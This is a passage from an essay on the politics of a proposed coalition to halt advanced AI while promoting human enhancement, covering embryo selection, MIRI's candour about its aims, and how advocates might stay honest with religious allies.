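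Universal selection wouldn't produce the people that Benson-Tilsen wants either. If it raised the average IQ by five points, about one person in 80 billion would reach 205, so a world of eight billion would probably still contain none. The narrow programme is the easiest kind of enhancement to defend because it changes so little, but that also means it can't replace the plan's stronger methods.

Disease screening might prepare the way for enhancement. The technology is almost the same for both, so clinics and researchers could improve their methods on disease first. Opponents can see this too. If advocates called disease screening the limit of their ambitions while planning to go further, they would confirm the suspicion that every modest proposal hides a larger one. They would do better to say that they hope to extend the programme and that each extension would need its own public decision.

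### How open to be with allies

In its May 2024 communications strategy, MIRI decided against political caution. Several people had advised its communications manager to be more diplomatic and to protect her credibility by not seeming weird. MIRI replied that many other organisations already build coalitions and trade concessions, and that some say less in public than their staff believe. It thought audiences know when somebody is manipulating them, and that only the "full unvarnished message" would persuade governments to do something as drastic as halting advanced AI. It accepted that it might lose some invitations as a result.

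A deal that links a halt to advanced AI with support for human enhancement has no obvious negotiator. The plan's best-known advocates prefer to state their views and let others make the deals, but most organisations that make deals on AI have no interest in enhancement.

MIRI has also been less blunt about enhancement than about extinction. Its communications strategy says in a footnote that MIRI eventually wants humanity to build smarter-than-human AI, but doesn't mention enhancing people first. Yudkowsky and Soares are much clearer on their book's website, writing that "humanity should be augmenting humans". They haven't kept this secret, but a pastor who signs a statement against superintelligence may never visit the website.

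Suppose this pastor persuades a network of churches to support the halt, and five years later a newspaper reports that some of its leading advocates want to use the time to breed geniuses. The report would be unfair to people like Benson-Tilsen, who wants parents to choose freely. The churches might still feel used and leave just as a treaty came up for a vote. In the invented legislature, losing the 40 religious and precautionary members would cut support for the halt from 60 votes to 20. If the pastor had known about the advocates' interest in enhancement from the beginning, some churches might never have joined, but organisers could have looked for other votes.

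An advocate of the two-part plan can be open about it without mentioning embryos in every speech about AI. Geoffrey Miller has defended emphasising work and marriage to conservatives and inequality to liberals. That is honest if the speaker believes all of it and wouldn't mind each audience hearing what the other was told. The advocate could meet the same standard by answering truthfully when asked about enhancement, and by telling potential partners about it before they commit.

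Governments have cooperated while openly disagreeing. In the Shanghai Communiqué of 1972, the United States and China each stated their views on Vietnam, Korea and Taiwan, and together listed the points they agreed on. A halt coalition could publish a similar document. In it, Catholic bishops would call embryo selection gravely wrong, Yudkowsky and Soares would call for human enhancement, and all of them would ask governments to prohibit superintelligence.
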